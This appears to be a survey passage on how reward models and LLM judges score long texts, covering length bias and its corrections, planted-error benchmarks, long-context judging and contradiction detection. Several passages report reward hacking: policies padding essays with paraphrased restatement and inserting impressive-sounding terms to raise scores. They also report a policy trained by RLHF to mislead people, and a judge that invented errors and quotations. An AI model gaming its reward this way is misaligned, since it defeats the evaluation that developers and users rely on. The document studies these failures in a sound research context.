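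In this method, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares the stories in a group two at a time on a single criterion, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest always carries half the weight, so the policy has little time to exploit any one criterion before the weight shifts to the next. Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion alone, overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, while performance on the criterion kept rising.

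None of the 13 criteria mentions repetition, so the score fell without an instruction to the judge to penalize it. One plausible reason is that absolute scores bunch together near the top of the scale once the policy has learned to score well, and small accidental preferences then decide which stories training reinforces. A pairwise comparison always has a winner, and the other stories in the group improve along with the policy. The study doesn't report repetition for pairwise comparison without the curriculum, or for the curriculum without pairwise comparison, so either could have caused the drop. Rubrics can also make answers longer, because each extra point an answer makes is another chance to meet a criterion.

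### Repeated ideas in new words

An n-gram score doesn't detect a passage that repeats an idea in different words, and such passages can raise a policy's reward in long texts. Wu and colleagues scored length against a suitable range that another language model predicted for each prompt. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. An essay within the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its word count divided by 2,700. An essay that stops at 1,500 words because the policy has run out of material scores 0.56, and adding 1,200 words of restatement raises the score to 1.

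The format scorer was supposed to prevent this by penalising overlap between sentences and repeated n-grams, and it did discourage plain copying. The policy instead learned to insert repeated passages with slight alterations. To leave no run of n words intact, a text only needs to change every nth word, so a filter that looks for runs of four words misses a copy in which three quarters of the words are the same. A full paraphrase leaves even less to find. These two sentences do not share even two consecutive words:

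- The new bridge shortened journeys for commuters in the northern suburbs.
- People who travel to work from the north of the city now get there faster, thanks to the bridge.

A filter can also compare meaning, and the format scorer used some measure of semantic overlap. But the sections of a report without padding are also close in meaning because they cover one subject, so a threshold strict enough to catch every paraphrase would presumably penalize them too.

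The writing scorer did little to prevent repetition either. It was a reward model trained on pairs that people had labelled for overall quality, and a restated paragraph is as fluent and relevant as the original. If restating raises the length score and leaves the writing score unchanged, the average of the advantages rises, and the policy learns to restate. The writing scorer also gave slightly higher scores to sophisticated-sounding terms, so the policy inserted them where the meaning didn't require them, and it reused stock openings across outputs.

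Wu and colleagues responded with stricter format checks and a multi-stage repetition detector that checks for repeated patterns as well as repeated wording. The paper doesn't describe the stages or measure the detector's effect separately. It reports that the measures together substantially reduced the most common tricks but did not eliminate them. The paper's win rates are weak evidence of how much padding was left, because the judge's instructions call for sufficient "depth, length, and detail" and permit repetition that is "properly justified".

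### Subtracting a fixed amount per word

The simplest fix, which Singhal and others tested in 2023, subtracts a constant times the length from every score. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 for each useful fact and 0.2 for every 100 words of any kind. An answer with six useful facts in 400 words scores 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8. Padding it to 700 words without adding facts raises the score to 4.4, which gives the padded version a 65% chance of beating the original under Bradley–Terry. The table adds two 700-word answers that contain more facts.

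| Answer | Words | Facts | Score | Minus 0.2 per 100 words | Minus 0.5 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 400 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Padded | 700 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| One more fact | 700 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Two more facts | 700 | 8 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Subtracting 0.2 points per 100 words exactly cancels the bias toward length. The answers with more facts keep their full advantage over the plain answer, but the padded answer now ties with the plain one. Best-of-n would choose between those two at random, although a reader would want the shorter one.

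In practice the developer sees only the scores and doesn't know the figure of 0.2. The obvious way to estimate it is to fit a line to the scores of many answers, plotted against length. If longer answers in that collection tend to contain more facts, with 0.6 more for every extra 100 words, the slope of the line is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 per 100 words correctly puts the padded answer well below the plain one. But the answer with one more fact now also scores below the plain one, and the answer with two more leads it by only 0.1 instead of 1.0. The main objection to length corrections is that, where good answers tend to be longer, removing everything that correlates with length also removes deserved credit.

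In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a length penalty had little effect of any kind. They used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs, trained a policy on them with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the model they had started from. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Reward model | Agrees with people when they chose the longer answer | Agrees when they chose the shorter | Policy's average length (tokens) | Win rate, corrected for length |
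|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

ODIN, an earlier method, splits the score between two output layers, one for length and one for quality. Like the length penalty, it assumes that the score rises linearly with length.

### Fitting the curve

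The last row of the table shows Zhao and colleagues' method, which drops this assumption. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. Then they train a second, very small network to predict the score from only the number of tokens in an answer, so it can learn only the curve that links length to score.

The last stage trains the reward model further with both the usual pairwise loss and a penalty equal to the absolute correlation between the model's scores and the curve's predictions. The penalty is zero when the scores and predictions have no linear relationship. The way scores depend on length may change during this stage, so the program alternates between the two networks every eight steps and keeps refitting the curve. A related method, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), needs no retraining. It estimates the part of a score that comes from length by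 fitting a line through the scores of answers of similar length.

The curve rose steeply and in a nearly straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter, and in some cases sloped slightly downwards. A constant penalty with a slope that suits an 80-token answer would therefore penalize an 800-token answer far too heavily.

The method shortened the DPO policy's answers by 31% and raised its length-corrected win rate by 3.6 points. In best-of-8 selection, it cut the average answer from 148 to 125 tokens and raised the corrected win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%. With Gemma2-9B, the reward model agreed with people who had chosen the shorter answer 66% of the time, up from 48%, and win rates rose by 2.1 points for DPO and 3.8 for best-of-8.

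### Asking what length causes

Penalizing correlation with length is open to the same objection as the steeper line in the worked example. If longer answers contain more facts, a reward model can make its scores uncorrelated with length only by subtracting points for added words. In the example, it would have to set its length weight to −0.3 per 100 words, which cancels the average credit for facts and produces exactly the scores in the last column. The pairwise loss counteracts this, so a real reward model would probably learn a smaller length penalty.

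Causal regularisation aims at a narrower target. The score should stay the same when someone pads an answer and changes nothing else, but it may still rise with length when longer answers contain more. In its simplest form, the developer collects matched pairs of a plain and a padded answer and adds

λ × (r(padded) − r(plain))²

to the loss, where λ sets the strength. In the worked example this term is 0.36λ, and it falls to zero when the weight on words does. The weight on facts doesn't appear in it, because both answers contain the same facts. If the developer instead labels the plain answer as the better one, training can go further and teach the reward model to mark padding down. RRM, a method from 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, also starts from a causal analysis but uses it to add training pairs that balance the data.

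The counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues are an example of this approach. For length, the pairs weakened the reward models' preference for the longer version but did not clearly bring the models' choices closer to people's. The approach also requires someone to confirm that the added text contributes nothing, which is easy for a sentence of self-praise but hard for a background section in a technical report.

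### Does the correction cost deserved credit?

The table from Zhao and colleagues allows a partial test. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. For every 100 pairs, the Qwen reward model therefore lost about four correct predictions where the longer answer was better once the fitted curve was applied, and gained slightly fewer where the shorter one was better. Overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost predictions were right for the wrong reason, since a rule that always picks the longer answer would get all those pairs right without any understanding. That may be so, but people must have chosen some of those longer answers for their detail, and accuracy alone can't show whether the lost predictions were based on detail or on length.

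The policies give better evidence. Even without adjusting for length, the DPO policy's win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3% for Qwen and from 59.8% to 61.6% for Gemma, although its answers were shorter and GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour length. If the correction had removed detail that readers want, the win rates should have fallen. For answers of this kind, the correction seems to have removed mostly padding.

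But the answers averaged only 115 to 270 tokens, or at most about 200 words, and came from everyday conversations, where a brief reply is often enough. Zhao and colleagues doubt that length and quality should be uncorrelated, because people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. In a 5,000-word report, an additional section may contain the evidence for the conclusion, and a correction learned from short replies cannot distinguish that section from one that restates the introduction.

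## Single errors buried in a long text

A false statement may take up only one sentence in a 5,000-word report. A scorer that would catch it in a short answer may miss it in the report, and the sentence's position can matter as well as the report's length.

Part of the reason lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a false sentence has 20 tokens, each with 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a text of N tokens, the sentence's share of the total is

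(20 × 50) / (20 × 50 + N − 20)

The sentence would receive about 51% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 11% in a text of 8,000. For it to keep the same share in the longer text, each of its tokens would need about 400 times the ordinary weight. Real models have many layers of attention and may learn to focus that sharply, so only experiments can show how much length matters in practice.

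### What Long-form RewardBench tests

Long-form RewardBench, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, covers five types of task. For each type, the table gives the average answer length in tokens and the best accuracy any scorer reached.

| Task | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions from Quora | 1,463 | 1,013 | 87.5% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 77.5% |
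| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 81.2% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 83.1% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 90.2% |

More than 15 language models wrote the answers, and for the first four tasks language models also made the labels. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored every answer against them. The researchers picked one answer at random as the chosen answer and used three lower-scoring answers as the rejected ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the chosen answer with each rejected one, and the set stayed in the benchmark only if the chosen answer clearly won every time. For the reasoning task, a program checked whether each solution was correct, and the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one.

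The best overall scores are close together. The small reward model led with 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 74.6%, then Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model with 74.4% each. Random choice would score 25% on the first four tasks and 50% on reasoning. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

A score of 75% is weak evidence that a scorer can catch single errors. If GPT-4o and Gemini both overlooked a false date in a chosen answer, a scorer that caught the date and marked the answer down would lose points. The chosen answers in the first four tasks are also 33% to 55% longer on average, which helps any scorer that favors longer answers. Huang and colleagues reply that long answers often contain more useful information, which is probably true for these tasks.

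The reasoning task comes closest to testing for a buried error, because one wrong step can spoil a 6,000-token solution. Most reward models were right about 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason in writing before it decides, reached 90.2%. But a judge can solve the problem itself and check the final answers against its own, so this result doesn't show that Gemini found the faulty step.

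### Choosing among texts and scoring them singly

Gemini 2.5 Flash was not the only judge to do much worse when it scored answers singly instead of selecting the best of the set:

| Judge | Selecting | Scoring singly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

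Claude Opus 4 is missing from the table because its published figures conflict. Its total for single scoring is 58.9%, but its results on the five tasks average about 73%, and the higher figure would mean it lost almost nothing.

The benchmark counts ties as failures, which explains a good part of the drop. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored answers based on retrieved documents, it succeeded in only 6.8% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. A judge that gave each of the four answers an 8 or a 9 by coin toss would score the chosen answer above the other three 1 time in 16, or 6.3%.

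A finer scoring scale reduces ties. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had judges score 16 answers to each of 300 problems in math, science, programming and instruction following. On average, 10 to 15 of the 16 answers shared the top score on a scale from 1 to 6, but only two to four did on a scale from 1 to 100. The share of problems on which the top-scored answer was correct rose from 50% to 78% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and from 67% to 91% for Claude Opus 5.5. Subramanian divided the credit evenly among tied answers, so a harsh rule about ties doesn't explain the lower figures. The judges had information about correctness that was lost when they scored on the 6-point scale.

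The drop also has causes other than ties. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long research reports, scoring the reports one at a time also put some clearly different reports in the wrong order. Judges in that study often gave weight to dense tables and figures and overlooked whether the data were correct or traceable. A side-by-side comparison can draw attention to a number that differs between two reports, but a judge that sees only one report has to question the number without that cue.

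### A planted error at a known position

The planted-flaw test by Huang and colleagues isolates a single error much better than the main benchmark. They built it in four steps:

1. They picked 100 prompts at random from the benchmark, leaving out the reasoning task because an inserted error would break the logic of a solution.
2. Gemini 2.5 wrote eight answers to each prompt, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, and extended any that fell short.
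3. The researchers inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each answer. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to suit the surrounding text, and the harmful ones came from a prepared list.
4. They inserted a similar but true or harmless statement at the same point in another copy.

The fourth step matters because any inserted sentence may interrupt the flow of a text. If only the flawed copy had an insertion, a scorer could pass the test by detecting the interruption. Because both copies have one, the scorer has to respond to the inserted sentence's content.

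The description leaves some doubt about how many errors each flawed text contains. It gives the number of insertions as the length divided by 1,000, to keep their density constant, which could mean that an answer of 8,000 tokens contains eight errors. The total number of pairs suggests otherwise. With all the errors in one copy, there would be 100 prompts × 8 lengths × 2 kinds of error, or 1,600 pairs. The study has 7,200, which is exactly

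100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2

So an 8,000-token answer most likely produced eight separate pairs for each kind of error, each with one error at a different position. This also fits the study's reporting of accuracy by error position, which would make little sense if each text contained eight errors.

If a long text contains eight errors, a scorer with a 20% chance of noticing each one would notice at least one in 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of cases. It could then seem to do well on long texts even though it missed most of the errors. With one error per pair, accuracy at each length is the detection rate for a single error.

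The August 2024 version of GPT-4o detected errors fairly well in answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but generally did worse on longer ones. It also detected errors near the beginning or end of an answer more often than errors in the middle. Earlier research had found the same pattern when language models retrieved a fact from a long document, and called it "lost in the middle".

The other scorer was a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, also from 2024. Its accuracy depended much less on length, but it was clearly better at detecting errors towards the end of the text. It is therefore more likely to miss a false claim in a report's introduction than the same claim in the conclusion.

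If the pairs are spread evenly, each combination of length, position and kind of error has about 100 pairs. A detection rate of 75% then has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the general trends are more trustworthy than the result for any single combination. The test also covers only one judge and one reward model, so it can't show that all judges miss more errors in longer texts or that all reward models keep detecting them. It leaves out contradictions between distant passages, each of which may look sound by itself.

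### Why the end of the text?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the reward model's bias towards the end comes from its training. Both sequences in a contrastive pair begin with the same prompt and differ only afterwards, so the reward model may learn to give more weight to the later part of its input. They did not test this conjecture. It explains why a reward model might neglect the prompt, but less easily why it would neglect the opening of the answer, where the two texts already differ.

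*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) argues instead that reward models attend too much to later tokens because, in the usual design, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In the study's reward model, attention grew steadily through the text when the model ranked a pair of responses correctly, but jumped sharply near the end when it ranked them incorrectly. This is a correlation, and the study used a public collection of conversations rather than long reports.

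Training a reward model on pairs whose differences all come early could test the two explanations. This should move the position where the model performs best closer to the start of the text if training is the cause, but much less so if the design is the cause. Neither study ran this experiment.

In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the length of the training texts. They made 30,000 new pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained reward models and judges on each group. The reward models did about equally well on Long-form RewardBench regardless of which group they were trained on, while the judges tended to do better after training on longer texts. Developers can probably train a reward model on shorter texts without losing much overall accuracy, but the experiment didn't measure the effect on planted errors.

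### Asking a model to find the errors

A judge could also list the errors in a text before it gives a score. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on 973 Chinese financial documents with about four planted errors each. A model had to quote each faulty sentence and name the type of error. The measure was F1, which combines recall (the share of errors found) with precision (the share of reported errors that are real and correctly named).

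GPT-4o did best overall, with an F1 of 48%, against 64% for human reviewers, but it did much worse on the longest documents. On those, the best F1 of any model was 17% for company bylaws, 15% for listing prospectuses and 10% for bond prospectuses, compared with 58% to 60% for two kinds of short research report. The gap can't be attributed to length alone, because bylaws differ from research reports in other ways, and He and colleagues planted different kinds of error in different kinds of document.

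False alarms were as serious a problem as missed errors. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required financial reasoning, such as a growth rate that didn't match a table, but only 28% of its reports of such errors were correct. In the rest, either the sentence was sound or GPT-4o named the wrong type of error. If a judge subtracts a point for each supposed error, false alarms add noise to the scores and can outweigh one real mistake.

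These models date from early 2025, and two changes improved such models. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before answering raised its F1 on general errors, such as impossible dates, from 34% to 51%. Further training on documents with planted errors raised its overall F1 from 43% to 54%.

### A long prompt is not a long answer

Some tests of long inputs put the long text in the prompt. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, in which a judge reads a question, source material of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more answers. The judge must decide which answer is best, which often depends on a few passages in the source.

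A first experiment tested four open models on two of the tasks. With less than 1,000 tokens of source material, most did well, and one was right almost every time. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below chance (50%), and their scores never reliably recovered with longer sources. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one of the tasks.

Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so poor judgement alone can't explain a score of 0%. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs the models often broke the required output format, ignored the source, or wrote an explanation that contradicted their own verdict. The drop in scores therefore came partly from models failing to give a usable answer.

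Tang and colleagues then trained several models to judge answers using long sources. They first cut each source down to the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers from those. Then they restored the other passages and trained the smaller models to reach the same verdict from the full source. A second stage rewarded explanations that agreed with the verdict. Qwen3-8B's average over the benchmark rose from 31.3% to 43.9%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. Random choice would average 37.5%, so even the improved model was only 6.4 percentage points above chance.

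In October 2026, Subramanian tested newer models on 243 pairs from the same benchmark, with inputs from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right in 81.3% of cases without reasoning and 82.7% with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 71.8%. The next table shows accuracy by length on the 216 pairs short enough for every model in it. Kev-4B is a small model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text.

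| Input (tokens) | Pairs | GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 59 | 84.7% | 79.7% | 78.0% |
| 8,000 | 59 | 84.7% | 71.2% | 59.3% |
| 16,000 | 48 | 77.1% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| 32,000 | 41 | 80.5% | 73.2% | 56.1% |
| 64,000 | 9 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

Accuracy no longer collapses at 4,000 tokens for judges in general, although small models still lose accuracy quickly as the input grows. Judges have improved since 2025, but by less than a comparison with the first experiment suggests. That experiment used two tasks, while Subramanian sampled from seven and asked for only a verdict and a probability, which leaves less room for format errors. On the full benchmark's seven types of paired comparison, Qwen2.5 72B had already averaged about 65% in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 59%.

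None of this shows that GPT-5.6 would catch a false date in the middle of a long report, because a judge can be good at handling long prompts and still be poor at finding errors in long answers. With a long prompt, the judge can tell what to look for from the question and the candidate answers, and the source contains the evidence. In the planted-error test, the prompt is short and the answer is long. The judge must notice the false sentence without any hint, and often has to know the truth already.

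### When the scorer never sees the text

Every model has a maximum input length, and developers often set a lower limit to save memory. If a program cuts texts at token 4,000, two reports that differ only after that point become the same input. Even the best reward model will give them the same score, apart from rounding, so training does nothing to discourage errors in the part that was cut.

A scorer may also lack the material it needs to check a claim. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training against a reward model made a policy better at convincing people it was right without making it right more often. In one of the paper's two tasks, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Other researchers later examined the code and found that neither the policy nor the reward model had the full story.

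The policy, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, received a version of each story cut to 482 tokens, although it could have read about 4,000. GPT-4o judged that 89% of the shortened training stories lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check its claims against the story.

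The researchers first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They used a reward model trained on general chat preferences. Then they made three changes:

- Llama 3.1 8B, which can read 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2.
- Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
- New prompts asked the policy to reason before it answered and gave the reward model clearer instructions.

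Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%. In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but cut the story for the policy and withheld it from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The new model, the new prompts or both stopped accuracy from falling, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

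They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the story task with its specially trained reward model. In the other task, programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens, but didn't retrain the policy without these limits. The original team answered that it had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators with no time to read a long source. That is a reasonable thing to study, but it doesn't test whether a scorer overlooks errors when it has the story.

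A length limit on the policy's own output causes a different problem, because the scorer receives an unfinished text. In one run in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of the solutions at the start of training. These typically scored zero because the final answer was missing, even if the reasoning was sound. *PAEC* (2026) reports that a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of its outputs early in training, and warns that this may favor shorter outputs regardless of their quality. A policy that writes reports could likewise learn to leave out a section that readers need.

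Some systems reject an input that is too long, which at least makes the problem visible. Two of the models Subramanian tested could accept only 32,000 tokens. One of them, d1-ultra, scored 73.8% on the pairs it answered, but 45.9% when each refusal counted as an error.

Other systems give no warning. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 errors when it checked one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in batches of three and seven papers, and only 4 of 144 in batches of eight. In the large batches it reported errors that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and cited page numbers and invented quotations for them. The study is small, and the model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so the problem may have been opening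 the papers rather than reading them closely. Parekh and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the batch size fixed and comparing papers that the model fetches with papers pasted into the prompt.

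## Contradiction and incoherence across a text

A scorer can catch a false date from one sentence, but catching a contradiction requires comparing two passages, each of which can be flawless when read alone. Psychologists who study reading distinguish local coherence, where a sentence fits the ones just before it, from global coherence, where it also fits what the text established much earlier. Suppose a report states on page 2 that a clinic closed in March, and on page 14 that it treated 20 patients in May and 40 in June. The passage on page 14 is locally coherent, since its figures fit together, but it breaks the report's global coherence by contradicting page 2.

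A longer text also has far more pairs of sentences that could contradict each other. A 5,000-word report has about 250 sentences, which form 31,125 pairs, and doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Checking each pair separately doesn't solve the problem. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested a model trained to recognise contradictions by having it compare every pair of sentences within each of a set of short stories. The model correctly judged whether a story contained a plot hole in 53% of cases, barely better than guessing, and hardly ever found the right sentences. Whether two sentences contradict each other can also depend on the text between them. If one says that a door is locked and a later one says that it is open, they conflict only if nobody unlocked it in between.

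*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research which found that human readers also struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart. If the people who label contrastive pairs overlook a contradiction, their choices can't teach a reward model to penalise it.

### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

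The short-story study by de Langis and colleagues compared a model's internal processing of a contradiction with its later statements about the story. Of the 25 story pairs, 18 came from earlier research on human readers, and the team wrote the other seven with Claude and feedback from psychologists. The stories in each pair differ only in a situation described before a shared target sentence. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans. He is going to a formal restaurant in one version, while in the other the jeans are unremarkable.

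The team tested six open models, two of which reason in writing before they answer. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. A perplexity of 6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. All six models assigned the target sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story.

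The team then trained linear probes to tell whether a story was coherent from the model's internal state at a single token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in that state by a weight and adds the results, much as a reward model's last layer does. The team tried this at the end of the target sentence and at the end of the story. The coherent and incoherent versions have identical endings, so a probe at the end of the story can use only what the model has carried forward from earlier text.

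Finally, each model rated the coherence of every story from 1 to 7, with 30 variants of the prompt (three wordings in ten layouts).

| Model | Probe at the conflict | Probe at the end | Average rating, coherent | Average rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
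| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The probes were at least 80% accurate at the conflict, but the smaller models' probes did little better than chance at the end. Four of the six models gave coherent and incoherent stories average ratings less than one point apart. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap, which the paper gives as 1.66 points although the two averages differ by 1.86. Even this model rated the incoherent stories above the neutral midpoint of 4. Asking a true-or-false question about coherence worked no better. Ratings of overall quality, which are closer to what a training scorer produces, differed by at most 0.39 points.

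### Why the ratings show so little

The probe had an easier task than the judge, which explains part of the gap between them. De Langis and colleagues trained the probe on labelled stories and pointed it at the right sentence, while the judge had to find the conflict alone. A successful probe shows that the model's internal states contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it writes a rating. They also acknowledge that the probe may respond to surprise instead of incoherence, so it could flag a good plot twist.

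The information may fade as the model processes the rest of the story. Llama 3.1 70B had the best ratings and one of the two best probes at the end, which fits this explanation, but Qwen2.5 72B had an equally good probe there and its ratings separated the stories much less. The information may instead stay at the conflicting sentence, where later tokens could attend to it but would not automatically copy it. The rating scale also loses some of it, since five of the six models rated even the incoherent stories 5 or higher on average. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores computed from a judge's internal signals avoid this bunching at the top.

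Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a similar gap when judges compared two answers. They tested 50 open judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes of the same judges agreed 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. But the probes had no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram link the gap to surface features that sway the comparison. Such features can't explain the story ratings, because the two versions of each story look nearly alike, so there is probably more than one reason why judges' ratings fail to reflect what the judges have registered.

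Ratings from a newer model do detect contradictions, at least on average. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged 500 passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways, then compared Qwen3.5-27B's ratings with a distance computed from the same model's internal states. The table shows results for four of the nine types of damage, in units of the standard deviation they found when comparing sets of ordinary human texts with each other.

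| Change to the passages | Shift in ratings | Shift in internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 16.2 | 84.3 |
| Reversed cause and effect | 9.5 | 25.6 |
| Reordered sentences | 28.1 | 358 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 6.0 |

Both measures detected all nine kinds of damage. Contradictions and reversed causes were harder to detect than reordered sentences, a change that *BabelJudge* (2026) also uses to test judges. The internal states shifted much further than the ratings, but paraphrasing the text also shifted them more, so the raw numbers exaggerate the advantage of internal states. Both measures compare collections of passages. A judge can lower its average rating for hundreds of contradictory passages and still give many of them full marks.

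Perplexity was a poor way to detect contradictions in the same experiment. GPT-2's perplexity, averaged over each passage, shifted by 1.1 for contradictions and 1.4 for harmless paraphrases. GPT-2 is an old and weak model, but averaging probably hurt too, because one improbable sentence has little effect on a passage's average. De Langis and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only the target sentence, but a scorer can't do that without knowing where the conflict is.

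### Characters and settings

In 15 of the 25 incoherent stories, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event doesn't suit the setting, like Tim's jeans. Probes were generally more accurate on the setting conflicts. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models can judge these using general knowledge from training, such as what people wear to formal restaurants. Only the story says that Mary is a vegetarian, so the model has to keep track of that fact. If this is right, contradictions in reports are hard to detect, because a project's own dates, names and results are seldom general knowledge.

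The perplexity results support this less well than they seem to. Perplexity rose more for setting conflicts in absolute terms, but those sentences were already harder to predict in the coherent versions. In the 18 original pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity went from 16.0 to 31.3 for setting conflicts and from 6.3 to 11.7 for character conflicts, so it nearly doubled in both cases. De Langis and colleagues add that people took about two seconds to read either kind of target sentence. But they didn't test whether a contradiction slows readers more in one kind of story than in the other, so the reading times can't show that people notice both equally well.

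### What this may mean for reward models

A standard reward model computes its score from the internal state at the last token, which is where the probes did worst. This suggests that a reward model can detect a contradiction when it processes the conflicting sentence but lose most of that information before it produces a score. This is an inference, because de Langis and colleagues tested ordinary language models, not reward models. If it holds, the loss could be greater in a long report, where thousands of tokens may follow the conflict.

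Training on contrastive pairs could teach a reward model to carry information about contradictions to the last token, provided that some of the rejected answers contain contradictions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found a clear signal in internal states taken from the last token, after a prompt that mentioned coherence. A capable model can evidently carry the information forward when the prompt calls for it, but a reward model normally gets no such prompt.

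Developers could test the inference with a reward model whose score they can follow token by token, like the one in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In one example, an answer to a question about the capital of Italy began with "Rome" but then called it the City of Love, and the score fell as the mistake appeared. Developers could plant a contradiction in the middle of a report and check whether the score falls at the conflict and whether the drop lasts until the end.

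### Plot holes

There are only 50 paired stories, all short and simple, and the six models have at most 72 billion parameters and are no longer current. Ahuja and colleagues tested stronger models on longer texts. They took a fact from the opening of an old short story, had a language model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joined the original opening to the rest of the rewritten version. People then checked that each result contained a plot hole. The main test has 207 flawed and 207 untouched stories averaging 731 words, and a second test has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words.

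Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether there was a plot hole in 76% of the shorter stories, the same share as a group of English students, but in only 56% of the longer ones. OpenAI's o1 did best on the longer stories, with 61%. When o1 also had to point to the conflicting sentences, it scored 53%, while a program that always answers that there is no plot hole scored 51%.

The students mostly overlooked details, while the models also flagged errors that weren't there. For example, they treated a character's bluff as an inconsistency, or magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. A model that made these mistakes when scoring stories for training would penalise deception and magic in stories that need them.

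### Contradictions across tens of thousands of words

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, studied contradictions that models produce on their own in long stories, such as a patient named Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. Passages that contradicted each other about a story's geography were on average 31% of its length apart, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. Two Qwen3 models were 12% and 19% more uncertain about their next token in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole.

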